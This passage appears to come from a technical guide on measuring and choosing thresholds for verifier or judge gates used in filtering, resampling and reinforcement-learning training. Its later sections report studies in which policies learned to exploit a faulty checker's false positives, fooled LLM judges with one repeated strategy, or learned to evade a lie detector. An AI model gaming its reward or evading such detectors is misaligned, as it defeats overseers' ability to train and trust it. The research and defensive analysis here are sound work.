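With a TPR of 0.95 and a base rate of 10%, a precision of 0.5 requires an FPR of at most about 0.106. The lenient threshold's FPR of 0.30 is nearly three times that limit. A precision of 0.9 would require an FPR below 0.012. If only 1% of outputs are good, even a precision of 0.5 requires an FPR below 0.01. Calculating the maximum FPR before building anything can show that a precision target is unrealistic.

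The target should depend on what happens to the outputs that pass. If an expert reads them, the average number of readings per good output is one divided by the precision. That is 3.8 at the lenient threshold, 1.5 at the strict one and 10 without a gate. An expert who can do at most five readings per good output needs a precision of at least 0.2.

If nobody checks the outputs that pass the gate, the precision target depends on how much harm a bad output does. If a good output that passes does 1 unit of good and a bad one does $c$ units of harm, the gate does more good than harm when its precision is above $c/(1+c)$, as with the earlier cutoff for a single output. This threshold is 0.8 when a bad output does four times as much harm as a good one does good.

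A gate that clears this bar is better than passing nothing, but its threshold may not be the best one. Suppose $c$ is 0.25, so the bar is 0.2. The lenient threshold clears it with a precision of 0.26, and its value is 950 − 0.25 × 2,700 = 275. The strict threshold's value is higher, at 500 − 0.25 × 270 = 432.5. Only 16% of the extra outputs that the lenient threshold lets in are good, which is below the bar. Its overall precision still clears the bar because the outputs that both thresholds pass have high precision.

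A precision target needs a recall target too, because a gate can reach a precision of 1 by passing a single good output and rejecting the rest.

### The same gate in two jobs

The next table compares the earlier figures for screening 10,000 outputs with the results of resampling at the same two thresholds. The base rate is 10% in both jobs.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling: average draws per accepted answer | 2.7 | 13.0 |
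| Resampling: accuracy of accepted answers | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Screening: outputs left to read | 3,650 | 770 |
| Screening: good outputs kept, of 1,000 | 950 | 500 |

In resampling, rejecting a good answer only means a few more draws, while a wrong answer that passes becomes the final answer, so the strict threshold is better if 13 draws are feasible. In screening, an expert catches the false positives, so the lenient threshold is better if good outputs are valuable. The two uses therefore need separate minimums for precision and recall.

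### Verifier gain

Since precision is the accuracy that resampling approaches, subtracting the policy's own accuracy gives the improvement. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this *verifier gain*:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \pi$$

It is 0.16 for the lenient threshold and 0.55 for the strict one. Substituting the formula for precision shows why the order differs from that of Youden's J:

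$$\text{gain} = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,J}{s}, \qquad s = \pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

Here $s$ is the share of outputs that pass. The lenient threshold has a higher J (0.65 versus 0.47), but it passes almost five times as many outputs, so each passing output is less likely to be good.

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks that cover math, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. To test whether gain predicts real improvement, they paired each of 12 models as the solver with each of the 12 as the verifier. The solver answered until the verifier accepted an answer or had rejected ten, in which case the last answer counted. Gain predicted the measured improvement across the 144 pairs. The correlation was much stronger with ten attempts than with three, as one would expect from a measure that assumes unlimited attempts.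 Calculating gain takes only one round of verdicts, so it needs far less compute than resampling.

Lu and colleagues found that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a verifier. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate verifiers, but gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, and better solvers gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones. The base rate probably explains part of this. A model that solves 90% of the problems and approves all its own answers is 90% accurate as a verifier, but its gain is zero. Verifiers also accepted wrong answers more readily when the solver's answers resembled their own, so Lu and colleagues recommend taking the verifier from a different model family.

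Gain doesn't account for how many draws it takes to get an accepted answer. A gate that passes 1% of the good outputs and none of the bad ones has a gain of 0.90 at a base rate of 10%, but it accepts only one in 1,000 draws on average.

### How many answers to draw

Iyengar gives the exact chance of success with a limited number of draws. The policy draws $N$ answers to a prompt, the system submits a random one of those that pass, and it fails if none pass. Then

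$$S_N = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The fraction is the precision, and the term in brackets is the probability that at least one answer passes. Drawing more answers brings that probability close to 1, but false positives keep the success rate below the precision.

| Answers drawn | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 17.8% |
| 16 | 26.0% | 46.9% |
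| 64 | 26.0% | 64.6% |

With one draw, both thresholds do worse than no gate, which would be right 10% of the time. The strict threshold overtakes the lenient one at six draws.

Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, where an LLM judged patches written by an agent. With one attempt per issue, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which fits the formula to a small labelled pilot, used no gate for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. It came within 0.33 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, whereas always using 0.5 fell 2.62 points short. A team that changes the number of attempts should therefore also reconsider the threshold.

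The formula applies to a single prompt and can mislead when applied to an average over many. Suppose the policy is right 19% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, for an average of 10%. If TPR and FPR are the same on both halves, unlimited resampling with the strict threshold gives accuracies of 80% and 14%, an average of 47%. Precision over all outputs is still 65%, because most of the outputs that pass come from the easier prompts, whereas resampling gives each prompt one answer. Lu and colleagues calculate gain from precision over a whole dataset, so their figure will usually overstate the limit for resampling, though it may still rank verifiers correctly.

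Differences in difficulty can also make extra attempts harmful. Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. A correct program scored 1, a wrong program that passed the tests received a penalty between 0 and 8, and giving up scored 0. The attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a penalty of 4 for wrong programs, the best maximum number of attempts was still five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With higher penalties, it could be zero. Later attempts are worth less because the easy tasks are solved in the first few, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. If all tasks were equally hard, each accepted program would have the same expected value, so the best maximum would be either zero or unlimited.

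Another option is best-of-N sampling, which needs no threshold. On the software issues, it beat every threshold Iyengar tried when there were two or more attempts, partly because it always submits something. On GPQA, however, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several judges was right about 43% of the time, while accepting answers based on a single judge call was right 46% to 49% of the time. A pilot is needed to find out which works better for a given scorer.

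### Rules for choosing the threshold

A team can choose a threshold by setting a minimum for one measurement and maximizing another. In the running example, each rule leads to one of the two thresholds, as shown below.

| Rule | 10% base rate | 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision with recall of at least 0.90 | Lenient | Lenient |
| Highest recall with precision of at least 0.50 | Strict | Lenient |
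| Highest recall with FPR of at most 0.05 | Strict | Strict |
| Lowest cost, if losing a good output is twice as bad as passing a bad one | Strict | Lenient |

The second and fourth rules depend on the base rate, so a team using them has to re-estimate it when the policy improves. The other two use only TPR and FPR.

A recall floor suits a first stage that is followed by a better check. *CatRetriever* (2026) matches generated catalyst surfaces to known bulk materials and passes the matches on for further study. It uses the highest threshold that keeps at least 90% of the correct matches. That threshold is 0.84, and it gives a precision of 0.93. Precision stayed above 0.90 over the relevant range of thresholds, so requiring high recall sacrificed little precision. A recall floor can also keep a gate comparable across policies. Iyengar found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models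 passed a larger share of wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After the threshold was reset so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

A minimum precision is the natural requirement when nobody checks what passes. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, trained classifiers to detect which human values a sentence expresses. For each value, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on validation data, chose the one with the highest recall among those with a precision of at least 0.40, and kept it fixed for testing. For their baseline model, the average F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.43 on one pair of categories but fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another, where one of the categories appears in about 8% of sentences. They attribute the fall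 to overfitting. When there are few positives, a handful of examples can determine which thresholds meet the minimum.

A false-alarm budget limits the share of one class that the gate gets wrong. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) calibrates an LLM judge that detects whether messages between AI agents disclose secrets, with disclosures as the positive class. It chooses the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flag less than 5% of harmless messages. The budget excluded no thresholds, because none flagged more than 1.12% of harmless messages. No message scored between 0.35 and 0.60, so every threshold in that range gave the same F1 of 0.92, and the paper chose 0.50. A threshold of 0.72 from an earlier study gave an F1 of only 0.85 on the same messages. The published rates are consistent with a sample of 32 disclosures, in which case the whole difference is four more missed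 disclosures, but it is still a good reason to recalibrate a borrowed threshold.

A threshold chosen to meet an error limit can also exceed it on new data. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard that decides whether an AI agent's next action should run, wait for the user's approval or be refused. One setting requests approval for at most 5% of the actions that should simply run. Another lets at most 5% of the actions that need approval run without it. A balanced setting nearly met both limits, with error rates of 5.05% and 4.96%. On an email service new to the guard, the same threshold gave 16.49% and 7.69%.

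They also report balanced thresholds of 0.78, 0.50 and 0.38 for services with high, medium and low risk, and present this as caution where the risk is higher. But the balanced setting minimizes the sum of the two error rates (equivalently, it maximizes Youden's J), and that sum doesn't depend on the service's risk. The thresholds probably differ because the guard's scores are distributed differently on each service. A team that wants more caution on a risky service has to weight one type of error more heavily in the rule or set a tighter limit on its rate.

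A gate can have several thresholds if errors are worse for some kinds of output than for others. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict what a machine learning program will print, including any error message, without running it. The gate accepts a prediction if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise the program runs. Checking a predicted failure takes little time, because failing programs usually stop within seconds, while checking a predicted success means training a model to completion. The gate therefore accepts predicted successes at a confidence of 0.50 but requires 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on the search method. If these confidences were true probabilities, then under the earlier cost rule a threshold of 0.83 would treat trusting a wrong prediction as about five times as bad as an unnecessary run.

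The gate cut real running time by 30% to 40% across five search methods, with no clear loss in the quality of the final programs. In a separate comparison, skipping runs based on the model's confidence took 19% less running time than skipping them at random, with similar final quality. Two exceptions override the thresholds. A program with a new best predicted score always runs, because the final submission must have a verified score, and a program that the model predicts will time out never runs.

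## What do a gate's errors do when its verdicts train the model?

When a gate's verdicts train the policy, a wrong verdict changes what the policy writes next, rather than affecting only one output as it would in filtering. The gate's mistakes can therefore become rarer or far more common as training continues.

### How a verdict becomes an update

A common training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt. One step works like this:

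1. The policy writes a group of outputs, often eight, for one prompt.
2. The gate gives each output a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*.
4. An update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

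If two of eight outputs pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing output gets an advantage of 1.73, and each failing output gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when the gate's errors are *random*, meaning that every good output has the same chance of passing and so does every bad one. A good output then earns an average reward of TPR, and a bad one earns FPR. In a large group, the average reward is $s$, the share of outputs that pass, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. The expected advantages are therefore

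$$\text{good: } \frac{\text{TPR}-s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}} \qquad \text{bad: } \frac{\text{FPR}-s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $s$ from the numerator and leaves Youden's J (TPR minus FPR):

$$\text{gap} = \frac{J}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, good outputs get a higher average advantage than bad ones, and the policy improves. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, training makes bad outputs more common.

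Because GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, J has to be positive *within* prompts. The earlier scorer that only recognized easy prompts had a pooled J of 0.8, but it gives all the answers to a prompt the same verdict, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

The gap also affects how fast the policy learns. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of good output and one kind of bad, the share of good outputs grows at the rate

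$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}\,\big[\pi(1-\pi)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. The squared term makes learning slow on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If the policy never gets a prompt right, there is nothing to reinforce.

At a given base rate, the gap ranks gates in the same order as the Matthews correlation, which is the gap multiplied by $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$. This ranking can place a gate with a lower J above one with a higher J, as it does for the lenient and strict gates at a base rate of 10%.

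| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Gap in very large groups | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| Gap in groups of eight | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| Groups of eight with no signal | 3% | 53% |

The strict gate passes few outputs, so each one that passes stands out more. But with groups of eight, the strict gate passes no outputs in more than half the groups, so the lenient gate is again the better choice.

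### Random errors in practice

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They treated unit-test verdicts as the truth and flipped some at random to set the TPR and FPR. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run, on 10,239 problems. The last column below shows the share of 594 other problems that the policy solved on the first attempt.

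| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. (Part of the fall at −0.1 may have another cause, since a policy that gets worse may write answers that exceed the length limit, and those score zero.)

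Of the two gates with a J of 0.3, one passes every good program and 70% of the bad ones, while the other rejects every bad program and 70% of the good ones. The policy did better with the second gate, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives when J is equal. The difference is only about eight problems out of 594, though it is an average over five runs.

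The paper connects this result to its theory of how training ends, but that theory predicts the opposite, that late in training errors disappear faster when the gate never rejects a good output. The formula for the gap explains the result better. At the experiment's base rate of 12.8% and group size of eight, the gap is about 0.75 for the gate that makes only false negatives and 0.60 for the one that makes only false positives. The order reverses when more than half the outputs are good. So if errors are random and J is equal, false positives should slow learning more than false negatives on hard prompts, and less on easy ones.

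Rad and colleagues' theory, which they summarize as "rate, not fate," predicts that random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the runs with noisy verdicts were still behind when training stopped. The theory also has an exception when training includes a *KL penalty*, which many developers add to discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point. The policy then settles at a level that depends on J, and longer training doesn't remove that dependence.

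Other studies have found both more and less tolerance for random errors. In one of the 58 studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of its training questions had inverted rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model of about the same size collapsed when only 30% of the questions had inverted rewards, although the average J was 0.4. In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

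Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which J is zero, raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, which seems to contradict the theory. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. With random rewards, other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have memorized some test questions, or the training algorithm may strengthen useful habits the model already has. Either way, an improving policy doesn't prove that the gate's verdicts are informative, so a team should compare its results with a run that uses random verdicts.

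### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

So far we have assumed that every bad output has the same chance of passing. The review finds that real gates often break this assumption, and that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. A *systematic* error depends on some property of the output, such as its format or wording. If the policy can produce that property, it can learn to trigger the error, but it can't learn to trigger a random error.

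Suppose that 10% of a policy's outputs are good and always pass the gate, 5% are bad but always pass, and the other 85% are bad and always fail. TPR is then 1, FPR is 0.056 and J is 0.94, close to its maximum of 1. But the bad outputs that pass get the same reward as the good ones. If training makes both more common in proportion until no other outputs remain, two thirds of the policy's outputs will be good and one third bad. Every output will then pass, so J will be zero and learning will stop.

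Suppose the gate also rejects a fifth of the good outputs at random. J still starts at 0.74, but the bad outputs that the gate wrongly accepts get a higher average reward than good ones do. Training therefore keeps shifting the policy toward those bad outputs, and the policy may eventually produce nothing else.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues produced both outcomes in a controlled experiment (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026). They trained two models to add several decimal numbers, a task where a program can check the answer exactly, and built specific errors into the checker. This table shows the models' true accuracy, in percent, on 500 new questions.

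| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything with a certain word (first word) | 64.3 | 54.3 |
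| Passes anything with a certain word (second word) | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then passed, so the policy had little to learn from and the policy's accuracy plateaued.

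The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. The first came with ordinary, mostly sound working, so accuracy still rose before it stalled. The second came with made-up results, and accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a checker that accepted anything containing a particular three-word phrase. Phrases that were common at the start and typical of wrong answers led to collapse, while those typical of right answers tended to lead to a plateau. Phrases that were rarer and typical of wrong answers usually faded without doing harm.

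Two of their other experiments show why J at the start of training is a poor guide to the result. In one, they halved the range of accepted near misses, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial FPR and so raised J, but the policies ended up worse, probably because the checker rewarded them for consistently guessing too high or too low. In the other, the checker rejected every answer written in English. J was close to zero at first, yet Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

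The same gate can also be dangerous for one policy and harmless for another. When training started from a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, the second word did no damage because the model never used it.

When a perfect checker replaced the faulty one on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct work.

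The task was simple and the errors were artificial, but the review reports similar failures with real judges. In one study, five of ten runs trained against an LLM judge collapsed on math problems. Retraining the judge on the outputs it had wrongly accepted cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found outputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters.

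Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that whether training produced honest models or ones that evaded the detector depended partly on the detector's true positive rate, which is the share of deceptive answers it caught.

### False positives that did little damage

Systematic false positives don't always ruin training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small coding model with two sets of unit tests in a pre-registered experiment. The weak suite had about three tests per task, and the hardened suite replaced them with about 105. Zhang did five 400-step runs with each suite on the same 250 tasks.

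Average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak test suite than with the hardened one. When stricter tests graded both models on new tasks, the model trained with the hardened suite led by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. The weak tests inflated the training reward but did not make the model measurably worse.

Some of the extra reward went to programs that were truly wrong. Of the 2,821 programs that passed the weak suite but failed the hardened one, 47.57% were truly wrong, and the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid test inputs or time limits. For two other models, the shares of truly wrong programs were 45% and 63%. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the weak suite, the hardened suite rejected every program that had passed, so all of the positive advantage went to false positives.

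Even so, false positives didn't become more common during training. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and Zhang concludes that training selected among existing errors and didn't teach the policy new ways to exploit the tests. But all the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and none improved much with either suite. The main model gained about two points on new tasks, so a loss at the upper bound of 0.75 would still be about a third of the improvement.

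The mild outcome with unit tests may not carry over to learned gates. A weak test suite misses particular bugs in particular tasks, and a program that gets past one task's tests usually won't help with the next. A learned gate uses the same scorer for every prompt, so a style that gets a bad response past it on one prompt may do so on all of them.

Training reward from a faulty gate can rise without any matching improvement in the model, so a team needs trusted labels on new outputs to measure progress. The team can probably also check before training which tasks are prone to false positives. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and noted which tasks had programs that passed only the weak tests. During training, 45.9% of the passing programs on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

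### Should a training gate favor precision?

If the policy can learn to exploit false positives, it may be worth losing some good outputs to avoid passing bad ones. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for this in a system of several LLM judges that decides whether an AI agent completed a task on a phone or computer, because false positives reinforce wrong behavior, while false negatives mainly make rewards rarer. The paper recommends giving up a little recall for higher precision once recall is high enough for good outputs to earn rewards regularly.

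Their own derivation limits this advice. They find, as Rad and colleagues do, that the average update depends on recall minus FPR, which is J. Giving up recall therefore strengthens the update only if FPR falls by more than recall does. Going from the lenient gate to the strict one lowers FPR by 0.27 but recall by 0.45, so it doesn't strengthen the update. Precision still rises from 0.26 to 0.65 at a base rate of 10%, so higher precision alone doesn't show that the change is worthwhile.

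Li and colleagues' system passes the test. Adding its reviewer, a component that looks for failures the other judges missed, raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. Their test set had 700 successful and 709 failed runs, which implies that FPR fell from about 14.6% to 6.3% and J rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76. The effect on training could be larger when good outputs are rare. At a base rate of 10% and with groups of eight, the earlier calculation gives a gap about 11% larger, although J rises by only 3%.

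The training results are less conclusive. The table shows how many tasks the policy completed on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The values of J come from the precision and recall on the same test set of 1,409 runs.

| Judge used for training | Precision | Recall | J | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 89.7% | 26.1% | 0.23 | 47.8% | 50.0% |
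| ZeroGUI | 85.5% | 70.9% | 0.59 | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis | 92.8% | 82.3% | 0.76 | 51.3% | 54.7% |

OS-Themis has the highest precision and the highest recall, so its success doesn't show which matters more. Of the other two judges, SEAgent, which has higher precision but much lower J, trained the better 4B policy, while ZeroGUI trained the better 8B policy. The differences are under two points, too small to settle the question.

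Li and colleagues also used the judges to filter 15,110 recorded runs for the policies to imitate. Training on the runs that OS-Themis passed improved the two policies by 6.9 and 5.0 points, whereas training on all the runs made both worse. Precision has a more direct effect here than in GRPO, because the policies imitate everything that passes. But this kind of training has no negative advantages, so the result is weak evidence about how to balance errors in GRPO.

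The review lists the choice between precision and J as an open disagreement. If the errors are random, J determines the direction of learning and, together with the pass rate, its speed. If the policy can learn to trigger the errors, neither J nor overall precision is enough, because a harmless false positive lowers both as much as one that the policy can repeat on every prompt.

### Judges that look alike until training starts

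Most tests of a gate use a fixed set of outputs, so they can't show how the gate will respond to outputs the policy later learns to write. These *static* tests can still identify very bad judges. In one study in the review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than before training, while those at 92% or more improved it. Above that level, accuracy may be less useful for predicting how training will turn out. A checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one on fixed answers improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

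*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge and trained smaller judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The study measured each smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples, then used the judges to train policies.

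| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on final scores | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | high |

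Agreement is 100 times Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Anyone choosing by the static test would have picked the second judge. Most policies trained without reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from their own judge while the gold judge rated them poorly. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it.

A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, trained against a judge that had itself been trained on the gold judge's reasoning, learned to write answers that misled both judges. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions several times didn't help. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A high score from a second, stronger judge therefore doesn't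 show that training went well, and people still need to read some of the outputs.

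## How many labelled outputs does the test need?

People usually have to label the golden set, so labelling is often the main cost of testing a gate. The number of labels needed depends on the metric, because recall uses only the good outputs, FPR only the bad ones, and precision only the ones the gate passes.

Suppose a team labels 2,000 random outputs and 10% are good. At the strict threshold, recall is calculated from the 200 good outputs (100 passed), FPR from the 1,800 bad ones (54 passed), and precision from the 154 that passed (100 were good). The estimate of FPR is therefore much more precise than the estimates of recall and precision.

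These parts can be very small. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse-Control*, built a gate that decides which stored advice to show an AI agent while it works. In a test on programming tasks, the gate passed 50 of 76 pieces of advice, and 47 of those were useful, a precision of 0.94. There were 65 useful pieces in total, so its recall was 0.72. Only 11 pieces weren't useful, and the gate passed three of them, an FPR of 0.27. With so few cases, the true FPR could be as high as 0.56. Precision was high partly because 86% of the 76 pieces were useful.

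### Testing a recall requirement

Suppose the gate must have a recall of at least 0.90. Requiring only that the *measured* recall reach 0.90 is too lenient, because a gate with a true recall of 0.88 would pass about a third of the time on 100 good outputs. It is safer to require that the lower confidence bound on recall be at least 0.90.

The *exact binomial* bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the usual choice. If the gate passes $k$ of $n$ good outputs, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the recall $p$ at which a result of $k$ or better has a probability of only 5%:

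$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

If the gate passes 95 of 100 good outputs, the bound is about 0.898, so the gate narrowly fails the test. If it passes 190 of 200, the measured recall is still 0.95, but the bound rises to about 0.92 and the gate passes the test.

A gate with a true recall below 0.90 has at most a 5% chance of passing this test, however small the golden set. Extra labels mainly reduce the chance that a good gate fails. The next table shows how often a gate with a true recall of 0.95 would pass.

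| Good outputs labelled | Must pass at least | Chance that the gate passes the test | Random labels needed at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 28% | 500 |
| 100 | 96 | 44% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 188 | 80% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 279 | 95% | 3,000 |

With 100 good outputs, the team would reject this gate more often than not. The number of good outputs needed rises steeply as the true recall gets closer to the requirement. To give a gate with a recall of 0.92 an 80% chance of passing, the team needs about 1,300 good outputs, which means labelling about 13,000 randomly sampled outputs.

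### A precision of 100%

The bound is simpler when a gate makes no errors in the test. If its true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-e)^n$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is about $3/n$. The *rule of three* therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ cases without an error.

Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, tested an LLM judge on 292 attempts by software tools to combine conflicting edits to a program. The human labels agreed with all 117 of the judge's acceptances, so Shen reports 100% precision and concludes that an acceptance is trustworthy. By the rule of three, up to about 2.5% of acceptances could still be wrong.

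Even that limit applies only when 62% of attempts are acceptable, as in this test. The judge passed none of the 111 unacceptable attempts, so its FPR could be as high as 2.7%. With the judge's recall of 0.65, that FPR would give a precision of 73% if only 10% of attempts were acceptable.

### Outputs from the same prompt

The binomial formula assumes that every output is a separate piece of evidence. Several outputs for one prompt usually aren't, because the gate tends to get them right or wrong together. If each prompt contributes $m$ outputs and the correlation between the gate's errors on them is ρ, then $n$ labels are worth about

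$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If 200 good outputs come from 20 prompts, ten from each, and ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 54. With 54 good outputs, a gate would have to pass 53 to meet the recall requirement, so a measured recall of 0.95 would no longer be enough.

One can get a valid interval without knowing ρ by drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the outputs for each prompt drawn, and recalculating the metric. After a few thousand repetitions, the 5th percentile of the results serves as the lower bound. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) uses this method to compare JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities without any text, with 16 other judges. It resamples whole questions 2,000 times, which keeps each question's right and wrong answers together.

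An estimate can be very uncertain even with many test items if those items share text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that a document is out of date, and many of its test items share the same clause. One comparison has 210 items but only 14 clauses, and its estimate is +4 points with an interval from −30 to +35. For this reason, the paper calls its pooled recall, precision and balanced accuracy only descriptive.

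Resampling fails when a gate makes no errors, because no resample contains an error and the interval has zero width. A cautious alternative is to apply the rule of three to the number of prompts. Shen's 292 attempts include up to five tools' answers to the same merge conflict. If the 117 accepted attempts came from, say, 60 conflicts, the limit would be 5% instead of 2.5%.

### Looking for good outputs where they are common

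When good outputs are rare, most labels in a random sample go to bad ones. Labelling a larger share of the outputs that the gate passed finds more good ones, but it distorts recall if the team calculates it directly from the sample. Suppose a team labels 500 of the 3,650 outputs that pass at the lenient threshold and 500 of the 6,350 that don't. It should find about 130 good outputs among the first 500 and four among the second. Dividing 130 by 134 gives a recall of 0.97, which is too high because rejected outputs make up a smaller share of the sample than of the full set.

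The outputs need re-weighting, as in the earlier precision example. Each of the 130 good outputs that passed counts as 7.3, and each of the four that the gate rejected counts as 12.7. This gives the correct recall, 0.95, but almost all the uncertainty now comes from those four outputs. If the true number of rejected good outputs were at its upper 95% limit, recall would be 0.89. The shortcut yields 134 good outputs, compared with the 100 expected from 1,000 random labels, but that still isn't enough to show that recall is at least 0.90.

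A golden set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs has a similar weakness. If the strict gate passes six of 200 bad outputs, its measured FPR is 0.03, but the upper bound is 0.058. At a base rate of 10% and a recall of 0.50, precision is 0.65 at the measured FPR and 0.49 at the upper bound. If the gate passes 54 of 1,800 bad outputs, the measured FPR is the same, but the upper bound is below 0.04 and precision stays near 0.60 or above.

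The best split of labels between the classes also depends on what the team wants to know. Lee and colleagues correct a judge's pass rate to estimate the true share of good outputs, and they divide the human labels adaptively between good and bad outputs to get narrower intervals. For the lenient gate at a base rate of 10%, the best split for estimating that share would be about 19 bad outputs for each good one, because the error in FPR affects nine tenths of the stream. A team testing recall would want mostly good outputs instead.

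### Wrong labels in the golden set

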